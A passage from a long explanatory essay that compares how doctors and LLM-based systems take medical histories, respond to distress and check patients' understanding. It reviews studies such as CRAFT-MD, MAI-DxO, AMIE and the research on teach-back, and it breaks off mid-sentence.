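If nobody asks either question, as with a search summary, all 1,000 people still have a 10% chance of angina and have to get the same advice. Sending everyone for heart tests would include 900 people who don't have angina, and sending nobody would miss the 100 who do. Testing only those who said yes to the question about effort would find 80 of the 100 with angina and include 180 people without it.

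The question about tablets is less useful than the jump from 31% to 57% makes it look. If the doctor would order tests for anyone above 15%, everyone whose tightness comes on with effort gets tested, whatever they say about the tablets, and nobody else does. Their answer might change how soon the tests happen, but not who has them. If no possible answer would change the plan, the doctor can skip the question.

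Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that the answers are unrelated among people who have angina and among people who don't. "It comes on when I climb stairs" and "it goes when I stop" are nearly the same fact, so a doctor who counts them separately will be too confident that the patient has angina.

Questions in a medical history are often much better at ruling a disease out than at ruling it in. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement* cites a study by Alboni and colleagues of 341 patients who had fainted. A history of heart disease had a sensitivity of 95% for fainting caused by the heart (95% of patients with a cardiac cause had such a history) and a specificity of 45% (45% of the other patients did not). Having such a history therefore multiplies the odds of a cardiac cause by only about 1.7 (0.95 / 0.55), while not having one divides them by 9 (0.45 / 0.05).

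### Choosing the next question

Experienced doctors choose questions largely by intuition, but the choice can be calculated. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the possible diagnoses and *p* is the probability of each. It is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

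In the invented example, with the probability of angina at 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Asking about effort is expected to remove 0.10 bits and asking about tablets 0.05, so the doctor should ask about effort first. A yes raises the probability to 31%, which leaves the doctor less certain than before because 31% is closer to 50%. The question still reduces uncertainty on average because three-quarters of people say no, and their probability of angina falls below 3%.

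MedClarify, the system described in the paper of that name, uses this idea to interview patients. It works in a loop:

1. An LLM lists candidate diagnoses with a probability for each.
2. It writes questions that would support one candidate and count against the current favourite, plus one question about a disease not yet on the list.
3. The system simulates a yes and a no to each question and picks the one with the best score. The score is mainly expected information gain, adjusted so that telling two kinds of pneumonia apart counts for less than telling pneumonia from a heart problem.
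4. The patient answers, and a Bayesian update changes the probabilities.

In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest that had lasted an hour. An ordinary LLM asked ten questions, nearly all about the heart, lungs and chest wall, and asked twice whether the pulse differed between his arms. It diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify's ten questions included whether the pain went through to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking. It correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

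The researchers tested MedClarify on 469 cases with some information removed, using the open model Llama 3.3-70B and a simulated patient. It was up to 27 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering without asking any questions, and made about 48% fewer errors. This gain therefore combines the benefit of asking questions with the benefit of choosing them well.

The scoring rule also doesn't account for how dangerous a missed diagnosis would be, because it scores a question only by how much it reduces uncertainty. Doctors ask about warning signs even when a yes is very unlikely, but a rule based on information gain alone will tend to place those questions late or leave them out.

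Another result in the paper seems to contradict Hampton. When the researchers removed one kind of information at a time, accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results and 16.6 without imaging, but only 7.2 without symptoms and 1.1 without past medical history. This is probably because the cases were exam questions and journal puzzles, whose writers often put the deciding clue in a test result. Doing well on such cases shows that a system can use test results, which someone typing at home usually doesn't have.

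### When a written case becomes a conversation

For years, researchers tested medical LLMs mainly by giving them complete written cases, with the history already taken. Models have become very good at this. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model received emergency patients' profiles and histories that someone else had taken. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

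Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, measured what happens when the model has to ask them. Their method, CRAFT-MD, turns a written case into a conversation. One LLM plays the patient, answering in everyday language from the case notes. The model under test asks questions until it is confident and then gives a diagnosis, which another LLM grades. They used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them based on questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 did best, with these results:

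| What GPT-4 had to work from | Four answers to choose from | No answers given |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with follow-up questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The same conversation, condensed into a paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

The column without answer choices is closer to practice, because clinicians aren't given four options to choose from. In that column, asking questions raised GPT-4's accuracy from 13.3% to 26.4%, which closed only a little over a third of the gap to its accuracy when given the full case.

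Johri and colleagues suspected that models struggle to combine facts spread over many turns, so they had each conversation condensed into a paragraph. This recovered about four of the 19 lost points when the models were given answer choices, but made no clear difference when they weren't. The paragraph contained only what the simulated patient had revealed, so most of the loss probably came from facts that never came up in the conversation.

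GPT-4's questions don't account for all of the lost accuracy. A written case can include what a doctor felt on examination or what a blood test showed, which no interviewer can get from a patient's account, so a physician who had only the conversation would lose accuracy too. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the figures are better evidence of the gap between the two kinds of test than of how current models perform. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) does include a human comparison, in which OpenAI's o1-preview, the best history-taker among the models tested, did worse with simulated patients than general practitioners with less than five years' experience.

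A more recent study tested models' clinical reasoning without requiring them to ask for information. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reported the results in April 2026. Researchers gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms and then adding examination findings and laboratory results. Given all the information, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, more than 80% of the time. Newer models generally did better, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest overall scores.

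The models in this study did not choose any questions, because they received the next batch of facts however good their list of possible diagnoses was. An interviewer has to ask for those facts. If pancreatitis is not on the interviewer's list, there is no particular reason to ask about alcohol, and the fact that would have put it there stays hidden. The 80% figure may be harsh, since medical students did the marking and the announcement gives no score for doctors on the same cases. The contrast between the two stages is harder to dismiss, because the same models faced the same cases at both.

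### Results that favour AI

Some systems built to ask questions do very well. *Comparative Performance of agentic AI and Physicians in Taking Clinical History* (Steinbuch et al., 2026) tested three ordinary models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 3) on 52 published case reports and 20 invented cases with simulated patients. Each model ran inside software that checks after each answer which parts of a standard history are still incomplete and then asks about them. Three physicians, who did not know which model had produced which history, judged that the systems captured the relevant details with more than 85% accuracy. None of the models was the strongest of its time, which suggests that the checklist accounted for much of their accuracy. Builders can therefore reduce the problem of missing details with ordinary engineering.

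In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of its research system MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

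*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the test works. The physician or AI sees two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. An LLM called the Gatekeeper has the whole case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Inside MAI-DxO, a single model plays five doctors who debate each step. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work.

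MAI-DxO showed skill in history-taking in the case of a patient who had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. It considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The answer was yes, and it reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, identified an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong.

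Much of the performance comes from the underlying models, however. Sizov's *Microsoft says its artificial intelligence outperforms doctors' diagnoses in difficult cases* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, and that the panel of five added about four points. With GPT-5.5, the panel raised the score from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, the panel made little difference with either model.

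The comparison with physicians also needs some care, because the doctors were generalists working alone on cases that a hospital would pass to specialists. None of the hard cases involved a healthy person or a trivial illness, so the test doesn't penalize a system for always suggesting rare diseases. It also isn't mainly a test of conversation, since physicians in the earlier version of the study asked an average of 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case. MAI-DxO could order a CT scan when it ran out of useful questions, which a chatbot used at home can't do.

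*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) used more ordinary material, replaying real emergency visits for chest pain one step at a time. Four physicians from the same hospital diagnosed 36.8% of 307 visits correctly, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B diagnosed 57.0%. The physicians also took more turns (a median of eight against four) and spent about six times as much. They wrote their diagnoses in their department's terse style, while the models wrote fuller lists like those on a discharge form, which may have lowered the physicians' scores.

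The rate of missed emergencies matters more, and the gap there was smaller, at 33.6% for physicians and 24.8% for the model. The gap also varied by physician. One physician missed 26.1% of the dangerous diagnoses in the cases they handled, while the best-performing AI agent missed 43.5% on the same cases.

These results are strong evidence that LLMs can pursue a diagnosis through questions and tests. The best systems now do this better than generalists on simulated cases, though those cases don't involve a real patient.

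### Simulated patients and real ones

The Gatekeeper has access to the whole case, can interpret medical terms, and supplies any finding the doctor asks for. If the published case doesn't mention a detail, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible one. Nori and colleagues call it an "oracle" and say they focused on accuracy and cost rather than on how well anyone talked to the patient.

Real patients are much less reliable. They forget when a symptom began, or which of two tablets they stopped taking. They also take questions literally. The woman in the example might say no when asked about chest pain, because she feels tightness. Some facts are embarrassing or risky to admit. The Gatekeeper confirmed the hand sanitiser as soon as MAI-DxO asked about it, but a real patient on a ward for alcohol withdrawal has good reason to deny it.

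False denials make a "no" less reassuring, as the invented example can show. Suppose a quarter of the people who should say yes to the question about effort say no, perhaps because they gave up climbing stairs weeks ago and have had no tightness since. Suppose this is equally common with and without angina. Of the 1,000 people, 195 now say yes instead of 260, and 60 of them have angina. That is still 31%, so a yes predicts angina as well as before. But the number of people with angina among those who say no has doubled, from 20 to 40. A system tested only on simulated patients who answer truthfully will therefore look safer at reassuring people than it is.

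Doctors have ways to get past a patient's wrong answers. They ask again in different words ("any tightness, pressure or heaviness?"), ask when the patient last climbed a flight of stairs, and notice a pause before a no. They can also ask a relative or check the patient's pill boxes. Software could copy some of these habits, and patients might even admit to a machine what they would hide from a doctor. But these habits improve a test score only if the simulated patient is sometimes wrong. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) limits what its simulated patient discloses, so that the system has to work out what to ask. That makes the test harder, but a patient who withholds a fact until asked is easier to deal with than one who gives a false answer.

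The alternative is to use real patients. Google's AMIE has already taken histories from some, and Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients in that study will receive their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its assessments with the physicians'.

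## Guiding the conversation and responding to distress

A long run of questions can unsettle a patient who doesn't know why the doctor is asking them. If a doctor asks the woman with the tight chest what tablets she takes, whether she smokes and what her parents died of, she may wonder what this has to do with her chest, or decide that the doctor suspects something terrible. Doctors learn to prevent this by signposting, which means saying what comes next and why: "I'd like to ask about your family now, because some heart problems run in families."

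They also learn to give interim summaries. Partway through the history, the doctor says something like "So it comes on when you carry shopping upstairs, it goes when you stop, and this has been happening for three weeks. Have I got that right?" The woman can then correct a mistake before the doctor bases a diagnosis on it, or add something she left out.

LLMs are good at summarising text, so a chatbot could easily summarise what the user has said. A one-line summary would also show the user what the chatbot has assumed. If a daughter wrote about her mother and the reply began "You're asking about your own chest, and you haven't mentioned any other illnesses", she could easily spot the mistake and correct it.

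### Hints of worry

In *A model of empathic communication in the medical interview*, Suchman, Markakis and colleagues (1997) examined 11 transcripts and 12 videotapes of primary care visits for signs of emotion and how doctors responded. Patients usually offered clues instead of stating their feelings outright. If the doctor invited them to say more, they might then name the worry. But in most of the interviews, doctors did not respond to either the clues or the direct statements and returned to the symptoms. Some patients tried again, sometimes repeatedly and with growing intensity.

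Suppose the woman hints at her worry by saying, in a flat voice, "My brother had a heart attack in the spring." If the doctor replies "How old was he?", he collects useful family history but misses the worry. Asking "Has that been on your mind?" invites her to talk about it, and the doctor can still ask her brother's age afterwards. Suchman and colleagues list three basic skills: recognising that an emotion may be present, inviting the patient to explore it, and acknowledging it so that the patient feels understood.

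Levinson and colleagues (2000), in *A study of patient clues and physician responses in primary care*, analysed recordings of 116 visits, half of them to surgeons, made in Oregon and Colorado in 1994. Just over half of the visits contained at least one clue to the patient's feelings or personal life. Surgeons responded well to patients' emotions in 38% of cases and primary care doctors in 21%. This difference is uncertain because the study's averages imply that patients volunteered only about 40 emotional clues in primary care and 26 in surgery. There is stronger evidence that doctors missed most of the clues overall.

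Surgeons may also have had clues that were easier to respond to. Most emotional clues in surgery were about the patient's medical condition, which the surgeon was already discussing, while 80% of those in primary care were about psychological or social concerns.

Lack of time seems a poor excuse for missing a patient's clue. Visits in which the doctor missed one tended to be longer than visits in which the doctor responded well, and Levinson told ScienceBlog that responding did not seem to lengthen visits. This suggests that responding takes little extra time, though it doesn't prove that responding saves time, because a long visit gives the doctor more chances to miss a clue.

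Clinicians also miss emotional clues in written messages. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* describes clinicians who responded to patients' expressions of emotion by telling them to make an appointment, even when they hadn't asked for one.

### Twelve conversations with chatbots

In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) looked for these skills in three LLMs: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They took 12 long conversations from HELP-Med, a collection of 1,800 in which members of the public used an LLM to decide what to do about an invented medical problem. Two experts rated the conversations without knowing which model was used or whether the person had made the right decision.

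Their instrument came from medical school admissions, where assessors use it to judge how applicants deal with patients. It has four scores:

- Sensitivity covers empathy, validation and whether the patient feels safe.
- Structuring means organising the conversation, getting the essential facts and fitting explanations to the patient. Signposts and summaries belong here.
- Non-intrusiveness means leaving patients free to decide and involving them in the decision.
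- Non-hostility means keeping one's own irritation under control.

The models were almost always polite, but their sensitivity and non-intrusiveness were mixed, and they structured the conversation poorly. They rarely asked targeted questions, so users had to work out which facts mattered and how urgent the problem was. Most replies were neutral and factual. When the models expressed sympathy, they often did so in response to the first complaint but not later, when they gave potentially distressing information.

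One transcript shows most of these faults. A person wrote that they had abdominal pain so bad that it left them curled up. The model replied that the symptoms would probably be short-lived and recommended fluids and rest. The person then explained that this had been going on for months and that they had vomited twice in the past week. The model called the vomiting a cause for concern and raised infections, acid reflux and stomach ulcers, without mentioning its earlier reassurance. When the person asked how urgent this was and whether they needed to be seen that day, the model apologised and said it could find no relevant information. The person pointed out that it had just called the vomiting concerning, and asked again. The model still found nothing on urgency, but offered unrequested facts about diagnosing cyclic vomiting syndrome.

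The apology reads like the result of a failed search. An assistant that looks for a matching passage will find nothing, because no document records how urgent this person's pain is. A doctor would work it out from the patient's answers, and might say, "I'd assumed this was a stomach bug, but months of pain is different, so I'm changing my advice. I need to ask whether you have a fever and whether your eyes look yellow, to decide if someone should see you today." This reply expresses no sympathy, but it would probably calm a worried person more than "I'm sorry" did.

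Warm wording did not guarantee a well-run conversation either. In a transcript that earned a top mark for sensitivity, the model said it was sorry to hear about a "tummy ache" and proposed working out the cause together, but it never asked how long the pain had lasted. It suggested that the person had eaten too much, later sent an empty reply, and left the person to ask whether to see a GP.

Twelve conversations are too few to rank the models or to say how common these faults are. The researchers picked long conversations, which may be the ones that were going badly, and chose six of them because the person had reached the wrong decision. The illnesses were invented, so the people had little reason to be distressed, and no doctors did the same task for comparison. The models date from 2024, and newer ones ask more questions, so structuring has probably improved.

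### Kind words and good questions

*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulation with newer models, did include human clinicians. LLMs, eight human experts (psychiatrists and psychologists) and 14 trainees interviewed simulated patients based on 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records. Small models trained to imitate specialists' ratings scored the interviews from 1 to 5 for empathy and for interviewing skill. The researchers also measured how much of the relevant information in the record each interviewer uncovered.

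| Interviewer | Expressed empathy (1–5) | Interviewing (1–5) | Relevant information found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.22 | 4.25 | 82% |
| Trainees | 1.63 | 3.86 | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.50 | 3.63 | 69% |
| QwQ-32B | 2.13 | 3.72 | 30% |
| MedGemma-4B | 2.16 | 2.57 | 26% |

The human experts scored highest on interviewing, with 4.25 against 3.72 for the best LLM, but lowest on expressed empathy, with 1.22. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, scored highest on empathy, but its 2.16 was still poor on a scale that goes up to 5, and it found about a quarter of the information it needed. The other models roughly fit the same pattern, with those that found out more expressing less empathy.

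In an example from Yang and colleagues, a simulated patient reports constant anxiety and sometimes hearing strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asks whether the sounds are like someone whispering in the ear or come from outside, which a psychiatrist would need to know. It scores 4 for interviewing and 1 for empathy. Qwen3-14B says that this sounds frightening and exhausting, tells the patient they don't have to face it alone, and asks them to say more. It scores 4 for empathy and 1 for interviewing. It found only 7.5% of the relevant information in that case, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5.

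An interviewer can combine these replies. Saying "That sounds frightening" before GPT-5.5's question would add three words. The experts' low score is also weak evidence of how they treat real patients, because they were interviewing software and may have seen no point in comforting it. An automatic scorer that reads a transcript also can't give credit for a nod.

The bigger problem is that this kind of score, like ratings of empathy in written replies, mostly measures wording. Wording matters for acknowledging an emotion, the last of the three skills that Suchman and colleagues list, but someone has to notice the emotion first. This is easy with the patient who hears sounds, who says "always anxious" in the first sentence. It is harder with the woman with the tight chest, who mentions her brother but says nothing about being afraid.

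Timing also matters. *Characteristics of Physician Empathetic Statements During Pediatric Intensive Care Conferences* classifies families' responses to doctors' empathetic statements. In one example, a doctor acknowledges that what has happened makes no sense and is a nightmare, then stops. The parent replies that it will never end, because their son won't be leaving with them. In another, a doctor says that the team wants to do what's best for the child and goes straight on to discussing kidney surgery. The paper gives this as an example of families continuing the medical discussion and ignoring the empathy. It seems likely that the pause made the difference, though two quotations can't establish that. Like the second doctor, chatbots tend to move straight on, following one line of sympathy with several paragraphs of information.

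### What typing leaves out

A doctor who misses a clue in words may still pick it up from a face or a voice. For *How do you know what Aunt Martha looks like?*, Henry, Forman and Fetters (2011) filmed check-ups with 18 doctors and interviewed the doctors and 36 patients separately as they watched their own recordings. About half of the doctors' relevant comments were about non-verbal behaviour, most often body language, tone of voice and eye contact. Patients also mentioned non-verbal behaviour, including one who had felt unhurried partly because the doctor never looked at her watch.

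Such clues can mislead. One doctor took a patient's biker shirt, boots and beard as signs of a sceptic who would need a reason for everything. That judgement may have been right, or it may have been prejudice. The study recorded what people said they noticed but did not test whether noticing it led to better decisions.

None of this reaches an assistant that receives typed text. "I'm fine" looks the same whether the person typed it cheerfully or after ten minutes of crying. Voice assistants can detect the difference, but they often don't act on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice systems play an emergency dispatcher calling back someone whose call had dropped. The caller cried throughout and insisted nothing was wrong. The right response was to send someone to check. All four systems ended the call routinely in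 all five runs, as they did when the caller was calm.

Three of the four systems reliably reported distress when the researchers asked about it directly, so they could hear the crying. Telling the systems to pay attention to the caller's voice, and not to act on the words alone, made them mention the distress more often, but they still hung up in all but one run. This is the clearest case of sympathetic wording without the action that should go with it, although the voices were synthetic and each condition had only five runs.

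Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 voice systems on 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including healthcare. Each scenario kept the caller's words the same and changed only the sound, in a way that changed the correct action. Four leading systems followed the words alone in 6% of calls where they detected panic, gasping or grief, but in 52% of calls where they detected something quieter, such as resignation or confusion. Mangla chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs repeating. If the difference holds, it is bad news for medical use, because the patients in the older studies hinted at their feelings and seldom panicked.

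The fault looks fixable. One Gemini model acted correctly on 40% of emotional calls where the instructions didn't specify what to do. Its accuracy rose to 83% when Mangla stated the rule and added a written description of the caller's voice. But the description came from the script, so it was better than any the model would have produced by listening.

### AMIE on a video call

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AMIE, Google's interviewing system, that has a camera feed and divides the work among three agents. The Talker speaks to the patient and receives only the last five seconds of video, which lets it reply in under three seconds on average. The Perception agent analyzes a longer stretch and keeps a running list of signs, such as a dry cough at the start of the call. The Planner keeps a list of possible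 diagnoses and questions still to ask. The Talker draws on both lists in its replies.

The researchers compared this system with a text version of AMIE and with ten primary care doctors on video calls. Fifteen patient actors played 100 cases, and a separate panel of physicians rated the recordings. The doctors had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face. This was fair to AMIE, but it meant the doctors couldn't use the nods and smiles they normally rely on.

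The panel rated AMIE's empathy on video at 82% of the maximum and the doctors' at 71%. The patient actors, who had been in the conversations, saw less of a difference:

| Patient actors' ratings (% of maximum) | AMIE on video | AMIE by text | Doctors on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 76 | 70 | 69 |
| Putting the patient at ease | 84 | 76 | 82 |
| Building rapport | 81 | 66 | 82 |
| Interest in the patient as a person | 67 | 57 | 77 |

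None of the differences between AMIE on video and the doctors in this table is statistically significant, but Google's accounts of the study describe a difference in rapport, in opposite directions. According to the paper's abstract, the actors preferred the doctors for rapport. According to the company's announcement, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* by Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the doctors. The scores were 81 and 82, so a tie is the better description.

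Actors felt more at ease and better understood with video than with text, and AMIE earned 74% of the available marks for observing and examining the patient, compared with 41% with text. Its diagnoses were no more accurate with video, probably because the text version already got 90% of them right.

AMIE picked up much more about the patient's body than about their mood. In separate automated tests, it scored 88% on detecting signs of pain, such as wincing, but only 29% on identifying a person's emotional state. Nagda and colleagues also saw it detect a problem without acting on it, as the voice systems had done with the crying caller.

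The seven actors who gave interviews said that AMIE's empathy was consistent, while one compared doctors' empathy to "peaks and valleys" that depended on the day. They also found the conversation stilted, with some silences so long that they wondered if the connection had failed. With a real patient, AMIE could also reply too soon, because it responds once the patient stops talking. A doctor who sees someone struggling to say something can wait, but AMIE is likely to fill the silence. The actors were performing emotions from a script, so the study can't show whether a frightened person would feel heard.

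### Sympathy from a machine

Amelung and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disagreed about whether LLMs should use empathetic language, and some found the pretence of emotion offensive. In the conversations they studied, people often typed single words or changed the subject without explanation. This would be rude to a doctor but is a sensible way to use a tool. Amelung and colleagues would rather models give people the context they need to understand alarming information than learn to produce apologies and condolences.

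This objection applies to claiming a feeling, and much of what doctors do in response to distress doesn't require feeling anything. *Part one: conceptualizing clinical empathy* describes a shift in how researchers think about empathy in medicine, from what the clinician thinks and feels to what happens between clinician and patient. An assistant could do a useful share of the latter. If the woman types that her brother had a heart attack in the spring, it could ask, "Are you worried that this is the same thing?" If she says yes, it could tell her that the pattern needs checking soon and that angina is treatable. The assistant could say both things without claiming to feel anything, and together they would address a worry that many doctors would have missed.

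Even a good reply of this kind may not be enough when the problem is serious. The actors in Google's study were happy to use AI for minor complaints and for deciding whether to go to hospital. But one of them said text felt inadequate for something like a stroke: "I really wanted to talk to somebody."

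## Explaining and checking that the patient has understood

Once a doctor has an explanation and a plan, the patient has to understand both well enough to act on them at home. *Closing the loop* (Schillinger and colleagues, 2003) reports that patients remember or understand as little as half of what doctors tell them in an outpatient visit. Doctors often don't notice when a patient hasn't understood. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly.

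### Explaining a little and asking for it back

A doctor following the Calgary-Cambridge guide starts by asking what the patient already knows. The woman with the tight chest may think that angina is a small heart attack, and until the doctor corrects this, she will hear everything else as bad news. The doctor then explains one or two points in everyday words and checks that she has understood before adding more, because a patient who has heard ten facts in a row can seldom say which one confused them.

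To check understanding, clinicians use teach-back: they ask patients to say in their own words what they have heard, and explain again if needed. Talevski and colleagues describe a loop in which the clinician corrects the patient's version and asks again until the patient gets it right. If the clinician is teaching a physical skill, the patient demonstrates it.

Their review includes a study of 42 hospital patients with asthma or chronic lung disease who were learning to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86% used it correctly, and after a second round all did. If the teaching had stopped after one round, about six would have gone home using it incorrectly. The study had no comparison group, and people who use an inhaler correctly in hospital may not do so a month later.

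### Why "Does that make sense?" fails

Many clinicians ask "Do you understand?" instead, and patients "often simply say yes", as Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues (2019) note in *Perception Versus Reality*. Some say yes because they are embarrassed, others because they want to go home. In the talk *Does that make sense?*, Coleman (2026), a professor of family medicine, argues that relying on patients' own reports of understanding undermines the quality and safety of care. Even a patient who answers honestly can be wrong, as an invented example illustrates.

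A man with asthma has a blue inhaler for quick relief, and his doctor has just added a brown steroid inhaler. He asks a chatbot how to use the new one. It tells him to take two puffs twice a day to prevent attacks, rinse his mouth afterwards and keep the blue inhaler for quick relief. The advice is correct and he understands every word, but he takes "to prevent attacks" to mean that he should use the brown inhaler twice a day only on days when he feels an attack coming. If the chatbot asked whether the advice made sense, he would say yes, because he thinks he has understood it. His steroid inhaler works by calming inflammation over days and weeks, so using it only on bad days will give him little protection.

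A doctor using teach-back might tell a patient, "I've told you about two inhalers, and I want to be sure I explained them properly. How will you use them this week?" The patient says he'll take the brown one morning and night if his chest gets tight, and the blue one if that doesn't work. The doctor explains that the brown one protects him only if he takes it every day, then asks what he'll do if he wakes up on Sunday breathing easily. The patient says he'll take two puffs of the brown one anyway. The doctor hadn't mentioned that situation, so the patient couldn't have answered correctly just by repeating the doctor's words.

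The doctor's first question works partly because it attributes any confusion to the explanation. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, describe teach-back as a check on how clearly the professional has communicated, not a test of the other person's knowledge or memory. The question also requires the man to describe a plan. If the doctor had asked how often to take the brown inhaler, the man would have said "twice a day", and this correct answer would have hidden his mistake.

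A chatbot's answer can't prevent every possible mistake without becoming too long to read. A better answer here would have added "even when you feel well", and some chatbots would include that, but another reader will misunderstand something else.

### How often clinicians check

Schillinger and colleagues recorded visits between 38 primary care doctors and 74 patients with diabetes and low health literacy (a limited ability to understand and use health information). The doctors checked recall or understanding in 12 of 61 visits (20%) and for 15 of the 124 new ideas they introduced (12%), although these patients had the most to gain from such checks.

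Doctors may not realise how seldom they use teach-back. For *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, Feinberg and colleagues surveyed 16 doctors in training and recorded 80 of their clinic visits. The doctors thought they used teach-back 60% of the time, but they actually used it 2.5% of the time. After a one-hour course, they used it 53% of the time. This small pilot study suggests that doctors omit teach-back mainly out of habit rather than for lack of time, since the course did not give them longer appointments.

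Clinicians can find it hard to keep using teach-back, which involves asking patients to explain in their own words what they have been told. *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* (2026) reports interviews with 18 hospital professionals and four managers. Some felt insecure when teach-back seemed unnatural, and their early experiences with patients, whether discouraging or enlightening, influenced whether they kept using it. Software would not stop using teach-back because of insecurity or discouragement.

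### What teach-back improves

Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of teach-back, nine of them randomised trials, and judged it effective in 19. That count is generous, because it must include at least one of two studies with weak results. In one, of people with diabetes, teach-back improved immediate recall but made no difference two weeks later. In the other, a trial with 637 callers to an Australian health helpline, both reported gains narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

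One of the stronger trials randomly assigned 408 emergency department patients with low health literacy to teach-back or ordinary discharge. Those who got teach-back better understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up, but were no more satisfied. However, Şenol and colleagues report that a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues found no consistent effect on knowledge, though it found improvements in confidence and some health behaviours. *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management* found that stroke patients who got teach-back felt a week later that they understood their medicines better than other patients did. But they showed no clear advantage in what they knew about new medicines or in whether they took them, so teach-back can leave patients with the false confidence it is meant to expose.

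The best evidence that teach-back changes what people do comes from studies of parents measuring liquid medicines. Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. In one, 30% of caregivers who got teach-back and other help made a dosing error at home, compared with 54% of those who got standard advice. Most of these errors must have been small, because the average error was 1.0% of the dose in the first group and 3.3% in the second. An earlier trial counted only errors of more than 20%, which matter more. Among parents giving a daily medicine, 5% made such an error with the extra help and 48% without it.

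These results can't be attributed to teach-back alone. In both trials, the parents who got it also got picture-based instructions and a demonstration, while the comparison parents got only standard advice. In the trial that came closest to isolating the effect of teach-back, 85 caregivers got visual guidance on how much toothpaste to put on a child's brush, and about half of them also got teach-back. The teach-back group came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.40). Measuring toothpaste may be too simple a task to need teach-back, so this result is weak evidence about whether teach-back helps people learn to use a new inhaler.

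The evidence that checking understanding improves health is weaker still. In the visits that Schillinger and colleagues recorded, patients whose doctors checked their understanding had 15 times the odds of good blood sugar control after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 2 to 111). That is a far larger difference than one question could plausibly make, and doctors who check may also do other things better.

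Hospital readmissions have fallen sharply in some programmes that include teach-back. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart failure programme in which the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 27% to 10%. But teach-back was only part of that structured programme, which was run by staff from several disciplines. Patients can also know exactly when to take their tablets and still be too ill to stay at home. In another heart failure study, patients who answered teach-back questions correctly in hospital were not clearly less likely to return within 30 days.

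There is still good reason to use teach-back. A doctor who hears the man's plan for his brown inhaler can correct it on the spot, without needing a trial to know it was wrong. The trials don't establish how long such corrections last or how much they affect people's health.

### Long answers and reading level

Chatbots tend to explain a lot at once. In May 2025, Burns, Bice and colleagues gave two chatbots 100 questions that physicians had answered on a telehealth website (*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, 2026).

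| Who replied | Average words | Average reading grade |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 194 | 9.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 477 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 889 | 11.3 |

The reading grade estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs. The American Medical Association recommends grade 6 or below for patient materials, and the National Institutes of Health recommends grade 8 or below. Even the physicians wrote above both levels. Gemini's average reply would take most people three or four minutes to read, and a doctor who talked for that long without stopping would be ignoring the advice to explain in small steps. These models are now old, and the study covered only first replies.

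Reading grade is a crude measure. The usual formula, Flesch-Kincaid, is

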